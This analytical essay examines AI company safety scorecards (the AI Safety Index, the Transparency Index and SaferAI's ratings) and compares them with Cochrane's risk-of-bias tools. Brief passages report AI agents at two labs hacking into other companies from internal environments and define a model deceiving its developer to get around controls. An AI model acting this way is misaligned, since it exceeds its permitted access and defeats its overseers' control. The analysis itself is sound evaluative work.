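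A grading scale can also become stricter without anyone changing its wording. In the first edition, a B for risk assessment required "state-of-the-art" testing. A company that runs the same tests every year will fall short of that standard as the rest of the field improves.

The evidence of a real change in conduct is strongest for Meta. Reviewers credited it with more internal and external testing, a safety framework with more detailed threat modelling, and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. They also noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. The evidence is weaker for xAI. In December the institute told it to assign responsibilities in its safety framework and define what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In July reviewers made much the same criticisms, and the framework's grade fell from D+ to D.

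A company's grade can also rise while its conduct gets worse in one respect. The institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. But Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. Other parts of the frameworks improved, such as Anthropic's commitment to outside audits, and the domain grade combines the gains and the losses.

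### Domains that kept their subject but not their contents

The biggest changes in the scorecard came between the first and second editions. In December 2024 Anthropic scored 1.63, a D+, for Transparency and Communication. Seven months later it got an A- for Information Sharing, which replaced that domain.

The old domain covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risks, and companies' results on the Transparency Index. The new one covered whether companies published their system prompts, described how their models should behave, and reported serious incidents. The institute moved lobbying to Governance. Anthropic still hadn't completed the survey, but it no longer lost a fixed grade step for that.

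An A- is worth at least 3.7, so this one domain added at least 0.34 to Anthropic's total, which rose by 0.51. It accounted for at least 0.35 of OpenAI's gain of 0.78. It added at least 0.31 to Google DeepMind's total, which rose by only 0.21, so the company's scores in the other five domains fell on average. Zhipu AI fell from 2.17 to a D, which helped move it from fourth to sixth. Some companies may have become more open in those seven months, but nobody can use the published scores to separate that from the effect of the new questions.

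In December 2025 the institute moved lobbying again, this time from Governance to Information Sharing. Anthropic's Governance grade fell from A- to B-, even though the institute praised the company in the same edition for improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. The move may explain part of the drop, because the institute regarded Anthropic as relatively supportive of AI regulation, which no longer counted towards Governance.

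Anthropic's total barely moved over the last three editions, going from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66, partly because some changes cancelled out. Its Risk Assessment grade, for example, rose from C+ to B and then fell back to C+.

A domain's graders can also change between editions. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute imported SaferAI's assessment of companies' safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all got a D+. In December the institute's own panel did the scoring. Meta and xAI stayed at D+, but Google DeepMind rose to C+, which accounts for about half of its overall gain of 0.32. SaferAI's own ratings put Google DeepMind level with Meta, so the change of graders may explain more of the rise than anything Google DeepMind did.

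### The Transparency Index reversed its own ranking

Wan and colleagues report average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, and conclude that the progress made in 2024 has been lost. The rise and the fall need different explanations.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but the team collected evidence differently. In 2023 it gathered what companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports, in which they could disclose information for the first time. They did so on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise in the average score. Companies did become more open, partly because the team asked them to.

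In 2025 the team rewrote the questions. Only one of the seven indicators on a model's impact comes from the earlier editions, and all seven indicators on monitoring after release belong to a new category. The team also merged the separate indicators on accidental and malicious risks into a single set, so a company that had earned points for both could now earn fewer with the same disclosures.

The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored low. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 46, so they account for roughly five points of the 17-point drop.

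Six companies have been in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among them in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs climbed from 25 points to 66. Wan and colleagues also list how many points the other five lost between 2024 and 2025, which makes it possible to work out their order in the middle edition:

| Company | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2025 | Points lost, 2024 to 2025 |
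|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The rank correlation among these five companies was 0.70 between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators stayed the same, and −0.30 between 2024 and 2025, when the indicators were new. The drop suggests that the questions drive the ranking, but there are only five companies, and they had about a year and a half to change between the last two editions, compared with seven months between the first two.

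If the companies had lost points only because the new questions were harder, they should have lost similar amounts, but Meta lost 29 points and Amazon lost two. The totals can't show whether Meta had earned many of its earlier points on questions that the team dropped or disclosed much less about its newer model.

Changes in individual indicators can show changes in the companies. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though the index still included all three. Wan and colleagues call such cases direct regressions, and no change of rules can explain them. They also describe the nine indicators on computing power and the three on training methods as largely the same as before. A total for those 12 in each edition would cover only a small part of the subject, but the two totals would be comparable.

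SaferAI's ratings have a similar break in 2025, when its raters began to read only safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower after the change. Both companies publish a lot of safety research, which the new method excludes, so they could have lost points without doing anything differently. If the July 2026 update kept the same criteria, score changes since 2025 should mostly reflect changes in the frameworks.

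### How to tell the two kinds of change apart

Scoring the old evidence under the new rules separates a change in the company from a change in the scorecard. Write S(evidence, rules) for the score that some evidence gets under some set of rules. The change between two editions then splits into two parts:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

Scoring a company's documents from both years under the same rules shows how the company changed, while scoring one year's documents under both sets of rules shows the effect of the rules. Suppose a company scored 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and its 2024 documents would have scored 30 under the 2025 rules. The company improved by 10 points under the 2025 rules, but the change in rules lowered its score by 20. A reader who saw only the published scores would conclude that the company had got worse.

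Rescoring old evidence under the new rules works best for checklists such as the Transparency Index. The main difficulty is that nobody collected the old evidence with the new questions in mind. If the index's team didn't record in 2024 whether a company published its system prompt, rescoring would probably give the company no point for that year, and it would then appear to improve. Archived web pages can fill some of these gaps. Scoring the new evidence under the old rules is a useful check, because the two calculations can give different answers.

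A panel's grades depend on who the reviewers are, so the current reviewers would have to regrade the old file. The institute publishes its grading sheets in full. The July 2026 panel could have regraded the December sheets for only the five companies below the top three, in Risk Assessment and Governance, where most of them fell furthest. That would have been ten extra grades for a reviewer who covered both domains. If the panel had given DeepSeek's December file an F for Risk Assessment instead of its original D, the fall would have come from the graders and not from DeepSeek. Reviewers could tell the date from the model names, but they could grade the two files in random order.

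An easier option is to publish a total over only the indicators that didn't change. The Transparency Index could calculate this total from its existing scores, but the AI Safety Index can do so only for whole domains, because its reviewers don't grade individual indicators. The total would also remove only the error caused by changing indicators. The five domains that the institute left unchanged in July 2026 still had a different panel, different survey responses and new reference material, and most of the drops in scores were in those domains.

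## Do the scores track safe conduct or willingness to disclose?

The most stable result on the AI Safety Index is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in all four editions. In July 2026, no choice of domain weights could put another company above them. These three may run safer operations than the rest, but they would also rank highest if they just published more about themselves.

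### How openness could produce the ranking

Graders mostly see what companies choose to publish, so a practice that every company keeps secret can't affect a scorecard, however important it is. For example, the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade what companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their own models.

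Some indicators measure little besides disclosure. Five of the ten in Information Sharing cover whether a company signed or submitted something: a G7 reporting form, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

In the 2025 Transparency Index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six whose reports the Index team wrote averaged 25. Companies that agree to write a report may be more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as its terms of use or open model weights, which the team would have found without help. The report writers satisfied 4.6 of the six on average and the others 3.5, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.2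 for the full scores. This suggests that the report writers were somewhat more open, but that most of the gap probably came from the effort of writing their own reports.

Companies that wrote their own reports had their largest advantage on indicators about the data, computing power and other resources behind a model. On 59% of those indicators, they were the only companies to earn a point. Anthropic is a partial exception. It outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta even though the team wrote its report, but Anthropic's staff discussed the scores with the team at length.

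In July 2026, the AI Safety Index's domain grades had an average correlation of 0.85 between pairs of domains. Differences in either openness or safety practice could produce this correlation, and a little algebra shows why the grades can't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the variation in each domain's grades comes from companies' safety practice, their openness, and things particular to that domain. Suppose also that practice and openness are unrelated and each matters equally in every domain. If practice accounts for a share v of the variation and openness for a share d, then any two domains have a correlation of v + d. The grades reveal only that sum. The correlation between a company's average over the six domains and its actual practice is

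√( v / (v + d + (1 − v − d)/6) )

The table shows what this gives when v + d is 0.85.

| What the domains have in common | v | d | Correlation of the total with safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.85 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Half practice, half openness | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| One-tenth practice, the rest openness | 0.085 | 0.765 | 0.31 |

All three rows fit the published average equally well. Reworking the index's domain grades cannot show whether it measures safety practice well or poorly.

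The Current Harms domain offers a weak test because it depends less on what companies publish. Outside researchers produce the benchmark results, and journalists and courts uncover many of the incidents. If disclosure drives the grades, this domain should correlate least with the others, and it does. Its correlation with the other five domains averages 0.72, while those five average 0.92 with one another.

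The poor fit may have other causes. Current Harms covers subjects as different as user privacy and military work, and there are only nine companies. Still, 0.72 is fairly high. Companies that publish more also tend to do better in the domain where publishing helps them least, which suggests that the scores partly reflect practice, unless reviewers' general impressions of a company influenced their grades there too.

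### Openness is partly a safety practice

The institute counts openness on purpose, because openness makes AI development safer. When a company reports an incident or a near miss, other companies can guard against the same failure. Researchers can also look for mistakes in test methods that a company publishes.

Written commitments also let outsiders hold a company accountable, and Stelling and colleagues use this argument to defend scoring safety frameworks at face value. Their criteria focus on practices they think companies should document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but in their view frameworks are supposed to provide that kind of accountability. An explicit limit on acceptable risk also makes it obvious when a company loosens it. On this view, a company that tests carefully but promises nothing deserves its low score, because outsiders couldn't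 tell if it stopped testing.

They admit that this approach can underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents, and can overrate one that writes detailed commitments and doesn't follow them. Without independent audits, they say, outsiders can't tell which companies are underrated or overrated.

The risk of error depends on the kind of document the graders read. A company can't honestly publish detailed test results without running the tests, but promising to run tests takes almost no effort. Suppose half of all companies test carefully, and careful and careless companies publish each kind of document at the invented rates below. Bayes' rule gives the last two columns.

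| Document | Careful companies that publish it | Careless companies that publish it | Chance a company is careful if it publishes | Chance if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed test results | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| A promise to test | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In this example, published results are strong evidence of safe conduct, promises are weak evidence, and silence is fairly weak evidence either way. A grader who assumed that every company without published results was careless would be wrong about 30% of them.

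The real scorecards rely on these kinds of document to different degrees. SaferAI rates only the text of frameworks, so nearly everything it rates is a promise. The Future of Life Institute tells reviewers to judge its Risk Assessment domain by the tests companies have carried out, so high scores there are probably harder to earn by writing alone.

### When conduct and documents part ways

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is the clearest case of a company not doing what it had written. Stelling and colleagues add a detail about the capability thresholds in its safety framework. A draft of the framework included specific ones. Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained them. Because the raters scored only the final text, the missing thresholds could lower xAI's score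 but Grok 4's results could not.

The AI Safety Index can take such lapses into account, but xAI still ranked fourth in December 2025, with a C for Information Sharing. A company can evidently get a good grade for disclosure despite a lapse when the grade covers ten different things.

In July 2026, reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for retreating from promises to pause development. This retreat is harder to interpret. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and one reviewer thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places, and Meta rose to fourth.

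The ranking could still be right, even though this looks like a failure of the index to register conduct. According to the institute, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, and xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. A weakened promise may be better than none. The other companies also had less to retreat from, so they couldn't attract this criticism. Anthropic's openness made its change visible, and to that extent worked against the company.

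Disclosure can count against a company in other ways too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. The institute's grading sheets list this report under Information Sharing, as a public notification of an incident, and the campaign under Current Harms, as a safety incident. A company that had not disclosed the campaign would have avoided both entries. OpenAI told the institute in its survey response that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about incidents.

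Journalists and former employees sometimes supply evidence about whistleblowing that companies don't. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, nearly half the companies on the index, had treated whistleblowers in ways that didn't match their policies. This suggests that when nobody has leaked anything, a good policy is weak evidence of how the company would treat an employee who used it.

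Highly ranked companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also reported serious incidents in 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at both hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

### Nobody has tested the scores against later conduct

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with higher scores behave better afterwards or have fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues say that bringing typical frameworks up to the standard of the best ones could make companies substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". A validity study would have to test that assumption.

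Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to test whether the scores track safe conduct. Suppose one company has four incidents and reports three, while another has eight and reports one. Judged by reports, the first company would seem three times as dangerous, even though it had half as many incidents. Companies with more users and more capable models also have more opportunities for something to go wrong, and the companies that score highest on the index tend to have both.

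The small number of companies would be a problem even with a perfect measure of conduct. If scores had a true correlation of 0.5 with later conduct, a study of nine companies would find a statistically significant link less than three times in ten. Failing to find a link would therefore be weak evidence against the scores.

Testing the models directly avoids relying on what companies say. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December on a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and those with openly released weights did worst. This fits the index reasonably well, since Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of their best models and rank fifth, eighth and ninth. But testing a model can't show whether its developer has a working chain of command or would listen to a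 whistleblower, so it could confirm only part of what the index covers.

### Raising a score without changing anything

A company could raise its AI Safety Index score by signing commitments and returning the survey. DeepSeek hasn't signed the Seoul commitments or the EU code, and it didn't return the survey. If taking steps like these earned it the C for Information Sharing that xAI had in December, DeepSeek's total would rise from 0.47 to about 0.69, above xAI's 0.65.

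Companies don't always follow through on the safety commitments they sign. Z.ai and Mistral, for example, signed but lack frameworks. Reviewers still gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

Gaming the Information Sharing domain alone could reorder the lower half of the table, where the order is already unstable, but it couldn't put a new company in the top three. Even an A+ in that domain would raise Meta's score only from 1.32 to 1.82, below Google DeepMind's 2.01.

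A company could raise its SaferAI rating by changing only the text of its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 51%, compared with 34% for Anthropic. They meant this to show how much companies could improve by adopting one another's practices. But because the raters read only the text, a company that copied the best passages and changed nothing else would also score 51%.

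Smaller edits would also raise scores. If Google DeepMind changed "may" to "will" in enough places to gain one 25-point step on each of ten criteria of average weight, its total would rise by nearly four points, from 20% to about 24%, level with G42 in third place.

The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a company that publishes more isn't gaming it. Still, presentation seems to help. Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every answer from IBM, which scored 95, followed the sample's format. IBM also disclosed six things that no other company did, so its score reflects real openness as well as presentation.

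Reading a disclosure score as a safety score is a more serious problem. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had published nothing about how they protect model weights. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies had published such information. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, but Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to companies making new disclosures for the index. Some of those companies may have protected their weights just as well before they disclosed anything.

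### Evidence that someone else has checked

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information can't settle questions like these because it rarely includes exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential material, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff, and then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so some of them would benefit if audits became standard. Two others work at SaferAI.

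New laws and agreements will produce some of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets quote the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates for both laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors.

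| Rule | What it will add | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| Agreement between six companies and the White House | Outside auditors | Companies must hire them by December 31, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
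| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | 2028 |

The incident rules are narrower than they sound. Both states limit critical safety incidents to four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

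The espionage campaign Anthropic reported would probably not qualify. The reports also go to the authorities, so graders can use them only if officials publish them.

California's law may also give companies a reason to commit to less in writing. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. SaferAI's raters reward a firm "will" over a vague "may", while a company worried about fines has reason to prefer "may". Strict enforcement would make a high score for commitments mean more than it does now, because the company would have risked fines to earn it, but it might also make frameworks vaguer.

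Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading developers, while the top two aren't feasible yet. The first audits will therefore depend partly on what companies choose to show the auditors, a milder form of the scorecards' problem.

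Audits could also become box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warn. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also think a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a change to the model can make the finding out of date within days or weeks.

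Congress may go further than audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would each create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. A regulator's own test results would depend much less on a company's willingness to publish.

Even the first audits would allow a direct check on the scorecards. The White House agreement covers five of the index's nine companies, if xAI's parent company has it audited too. If the auditors used comparable methods and published ratings or findings, researchers could see whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also lead on evidence that isn't public. With five companies, only a perfect match between the two rankings would be strong evidence of agreement. The audits would also leave out Mistral and the three Chinese developers, whose low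 grades are due most to what they don't disclose.

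## Is it better to report each component separately?

Until auditors start publishing findings, graders of AI companies must rely mostly on public evidence, but they could stop adding the grades together. Medical reviewers faced the same choice decades ago. Cochrane warned against elaborate scoring systems in its first guidance, in March 1994. According to Pacheco and Riera (2025), in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Cochrane objected that such systems took longer, had not proved more reliable, and were more likely to lead reviewers to mistake a well-written report for a well-run trial.

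Cochrane did keep a summary. Reviewers judged each trial on four kinds of bias, then rated its overall risk of bias as low if it met the criteria for all four and high if it failed any of them.

In 2008 Cochrane published a formal tool and replaced the word "quality" with "risk of bias". Quality can include good practices that don't affect bias, such as calculating in advance how many patients a trial needs. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) introduced the current version. Peter Jüni and Penny Whiting, whose studies had shown how much a trial's score depends on the scale or the weights, co-wrote the paper.

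### One trial, two judgements

Reviewers use RoB 2 to assess one result of a trial at a time, because a trial can measure one outcome well and another badly. They consider five domains:

- **Randomisation:** whether the way researchers assigned patients could have made the groups different from the start.
- **Deviations from the intended treatment:** whether being in a trial led patients or staff to depart from the planned treatment, and whether the researchers analysed everyone in their original group.
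- **Missing data:** whether the patients with no recorded outcome could have changed the result.
- **Measurement:** whether the researchers measured the outcome in the same way in both groups, without being swayed by knowing who got what.
- **Selective reporting:** whether the researchers picked this result from several because it looked good.

In each domain, reviewers answer a few fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Reviewers can override it if they give a reason. The overall judgement is generally the worst of the five domain judgements, but "some concerns" in several domains can also make it high risk.

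In an invented trial, a computer assigns 200 people who have recently stopped drinking either to use a phone app for 12 weeks or to receive ordinary care. The researchers report how many people relapsed, based on urine tests, and how many days people drank, based on their own recollection. The judgements on missing data and measurement follow the reasoning in *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* by D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues (2026), who reviewed remote therapies for alcohol and drug use.

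| Domain | What happened | Relapse (urine test) | Days of drinking (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | The sequence was random and concealed, and the groups were similar | Low | Low |
| Deviations | Everyone knew who had the app, but nobody in ordinary care got it, and the analysis kept everyone in their original group | Low | Low |
| Missing data | 12% skipped the urine test, and the researchers counted them as relapsed; 98% reported their drinking days | Low | Low |
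| Measurement | Both groups took the same urine test, but only app users kept a daily drinking log | Low | High |
| Selective reporting | The researchers never published an analysis plan | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Overall | | Some concerns | High |

People who drop out of a trial like this have often started drinking again, so counting them as relapsed is reasonable. The log is a bigger problem. App users can look up what they drank and the others have to remember, so the two groups' answers could differ even if they drank the same amount.

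A scale that gave two points for low risk, one for some concerns and none for high risk would score the two results 9 and 7 out of 10. The argument for letting the worst domain decide the overall rating is that good randomisation can't repair a measurement skewed in favour of one group, even if a total of 7 looks respectable.

RoB 2 also handles unreported details more carefully than most scorecards do. Reviewers answer "no information" only when they can't make a reasonable guess. For example, if an experienced trials unit ran a large study and published it in a journal with tight word limits, reviewers would probably assume that the unit had generated the random sequence properly, even if the paper didn't describe how. They record their reason so that readers can disagree.

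### Assessors often disagree

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four experienced raters independently assess one result from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall judgement was only slightly above chance (kappa 0.16). The raters agreed most about randomisation (0.45) and barely agreed about deviations from the intended treatment (0.04 in trials that assessed the effect of being assigned to a treatment). Assessing each result took 28 minutes on average.

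The worst-domain rule may partly explain the low overall figure. Suppose a trial has no flaws, and two assessors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing a problem in each of five domains. They would agree about any one domain 82% of the time. But each has a 41% chance of seeing a problem in at least one domain, so they would agree about the overall judgement only 52% of the time. A single mistaken judgement can decide the outcome under a worst-domain rule, but would have less effect on an average.

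Agreement improved when raters worked out in advance how to apply the tool. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters assessed trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On a practice set of five trials, their overall kappa was −0.15, worse than chance, and each trial took almost three hours. They then wrote instructions for answering the signalling questions in that review. The practice and writing together took about 40 hours. Afterwards, kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11, and the time per trial fell to 41 minutes. Some of that gain may have come from experience rather than the instructions.

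Review teams often report much better agreement between their own raters. Two raters had a kappa of 0.91 in *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, and another pair had 0.733 in *How School‐Based Interventions Shape the Developing Brain during 3‐12 Years*. But colleagues who plan a review together may share assumptions that another team wouldn't make. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* tested agreement between teams on 109 physical therapy trials, using Cochrane's earlier tool. Two outside reviewers reached a consensus without seeing the original Cochrane ratings, and their overall judgements agreed with those ratings at a kappa of 0.02.

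Many reviewers also use RoB 2 incorrectly. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) looked at 208 reviews and could check 137. About 69% had followed the guidance, but only 29% of those with several main outcomes had. The rest usually judged whole trials instead of single results. *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials* (Moore, Higgins and Dwan, 2023) reports that Cochrane's editors saw the same mistake.

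Even careful users can misapply the algorithms. In one row of D'Souza and colleagues' table of examples, a trial whose staff know who is getting the treatment can do no better than "some concerns" on deviations. In the next row, which matches the tool, the same trial can still be at low risk if the trial itself caused no departures from the treatment.

The extra time also adds up. *Efficacy and safety of radiofrequency thermocoagulation target therapy for lumbar disc herniation* reports that its team had planned to use RoB 2 on 89 papers. They estimated that it would take about 35 minutes per paper, compared with 15 for the older tool. That is about 30 extra hours for each assessor.

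### A simpler tool with no overall judgement

Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, blamed RoB 2's complexity for much of this. A domain can have up to seven signalling questions, and they thought the terminology was daunting for the junior reviewers who often do the assessments. Their alternative, ROBUST-RCT, has six core items. Two cover randomisation, three cover the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors, and one covers patients missing from the analysis.

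For each item, assessors first establish what happened, for example whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting, and then judge how likely that was to bias the result. A review team can give the first step to beginners and the second to someone more experienced.

In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026), three medical students tried the new tool, ROBUST-RCT, on nine trials and had a kappa of 0.49 (interval 0.30 to 0.68). The fairer comparison is with RoB 2's separate domains, where Minozzi's raters had kappas between 0.04 and 0.45, because ROBUST-RCT has no overall judgement to compare with RoB 2's 0.16. Vidor and colleagues point out that more agreement doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers detect bias better.

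Wang and colleagues made the tool easier partly by leaving out a difficult question. Four of the first five junior reviewers who tested a draft misjudged whether researchers had analysed patients in the groups they were assigned to. The developers dropped that item from the core list and moved part of it into the item on missing patients, and later testers consistently got the core items right. Anyone who writes yes-or-no questions about AI companies faces the same temptation to drop the hard ones, because graders will agree more often without them, whether or not those questions matter.

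Sterne (2025), in *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials*, called ROBUST-RCT a "backwards step". It lets review teams set their own cut-offs for how many missing patients count as a high risk of bias. Sterne thinks no such cut-off makes sense, because the risk depends on why the patients are missing. He also asked how reviewers should use six separate judgements in GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Sterne led the development of RoB 2, so each side is defending its own tool. Pacheco and Riera, who don't take a side, note that ROBUST-RCT closely resembles Cochrane's 2008 tool, which RoB 2 replaced because reviewers misused it and couldn't reproduce each other's judgements.

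### Does blinding matter on average?

In the heparin study, blinding of outcome assessors was the only component that seemed to matter, and trials without it exaggerated the benefit by 35%. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, tested blinding on a much larger scale. It covered 142 meta-analyses with a total of 1,153 trials, and each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials. When the report of a more recent trial was unclear about who had been blinded, the researchers wrote to its investigators to ask.

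They then divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded ones. A result below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit of treatment.

| Who was not blinded | Meta-analyses | Ratio of odds ratios (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, who reported the outcome themselves | 18 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Healthcare providers, whose decisions were the outcome | 29 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
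| Observers, judging a subjective outcome | 46 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Trials not described as double-blind | 74 | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13) |

On average, blinding made no detectable difference. But the intervals for patients are wide enough to include a large effect, and an average near 1 could conceal bias in opposite directions in different fields. Moustgaard and colleagues didn't recommend any change in practice. They thought blinding might matter less than people believe, or that blinded and unblinded trials might differ in other ways that hid its effect.

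Having one blinded and one unblinded assessor judge the same patients avoids this second problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three studies that made comparisons within trials, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). So unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits, though by much less than 35%. The evidence on blinding patients and healthcare providers was weaker.

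Researchers have spent decades studying blinding, with well over a thousand trials to compare, and they still can't say reliably how much it matters. Assessing each component separately doesn't solve that, but it means a reader persuaded by MetaBLIND can easily ignore the blinding column and use the others. A reader with only a total score would need the weights and the item scores to take blinding out.

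### The AI Safety Index as a profile

The Future of Life Institute already publishes the data needed to report each component separately. The table below shows its July 2026 domain grades without pluses and minuses, which are mostly too fine for a small panel to settle.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
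| Anthropic | C | B | B | D | B | B |
| OpenAI | C | C | C | D | C | B |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | C | B |
| Meta | D | D | C | F | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | C | D | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C | D | F | D | D |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now look identical, although their totals differ by 0.27. Alibaba Cloud and xAI look quite different, even though their totals are only 0.22 apart, and the totals don't show where each is stronger. A hospital choosing a chatbot might care most that Alibaba Cloud has a C for Current Harms and xAI an F. Someone who worries about dangerous capabilities might care more that xAI got a D for Risk Assessment and Alibaba Cloud an F.

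Applying RoB 2's worst-domain rule to the full letter grades gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Meta, which has one F, gets the same overall grade as Mistral, which has five.

The worst-domain rule also makes five of the six domains irrelevant. All nine companies got their lowest grade, or joint lowest, in Existential Safety, so it alone determines the ranking, although it has the least influence of the six when the institute averages the domains. Under the worst-domain rule, Meta could earn an A+ in every other domain and still get an F.

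The rule suits clinical trials better because a good trial can pass. Sterne and colleagues expected low-risk judgements to be "readily achievable" for a randomised trial. No company got more than a D+ for Existential Safety, so applying the rule to AI companies mostly shows that the whole industry falls short of the panel's standard. That finding is useful, but a report can state it in one sentence.

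SaferAI's percentages produce fewer ties. Ranking companies by their lowest score in the four dimensions puts OpenAI first with 28% and Anthropic second with 21%, and drops xAI from joint eighth to joint last with Cohere, at 5%. But each position then depends on a single dimension, so a rater who interpreted one chapter of a framework differently could move a company several places.

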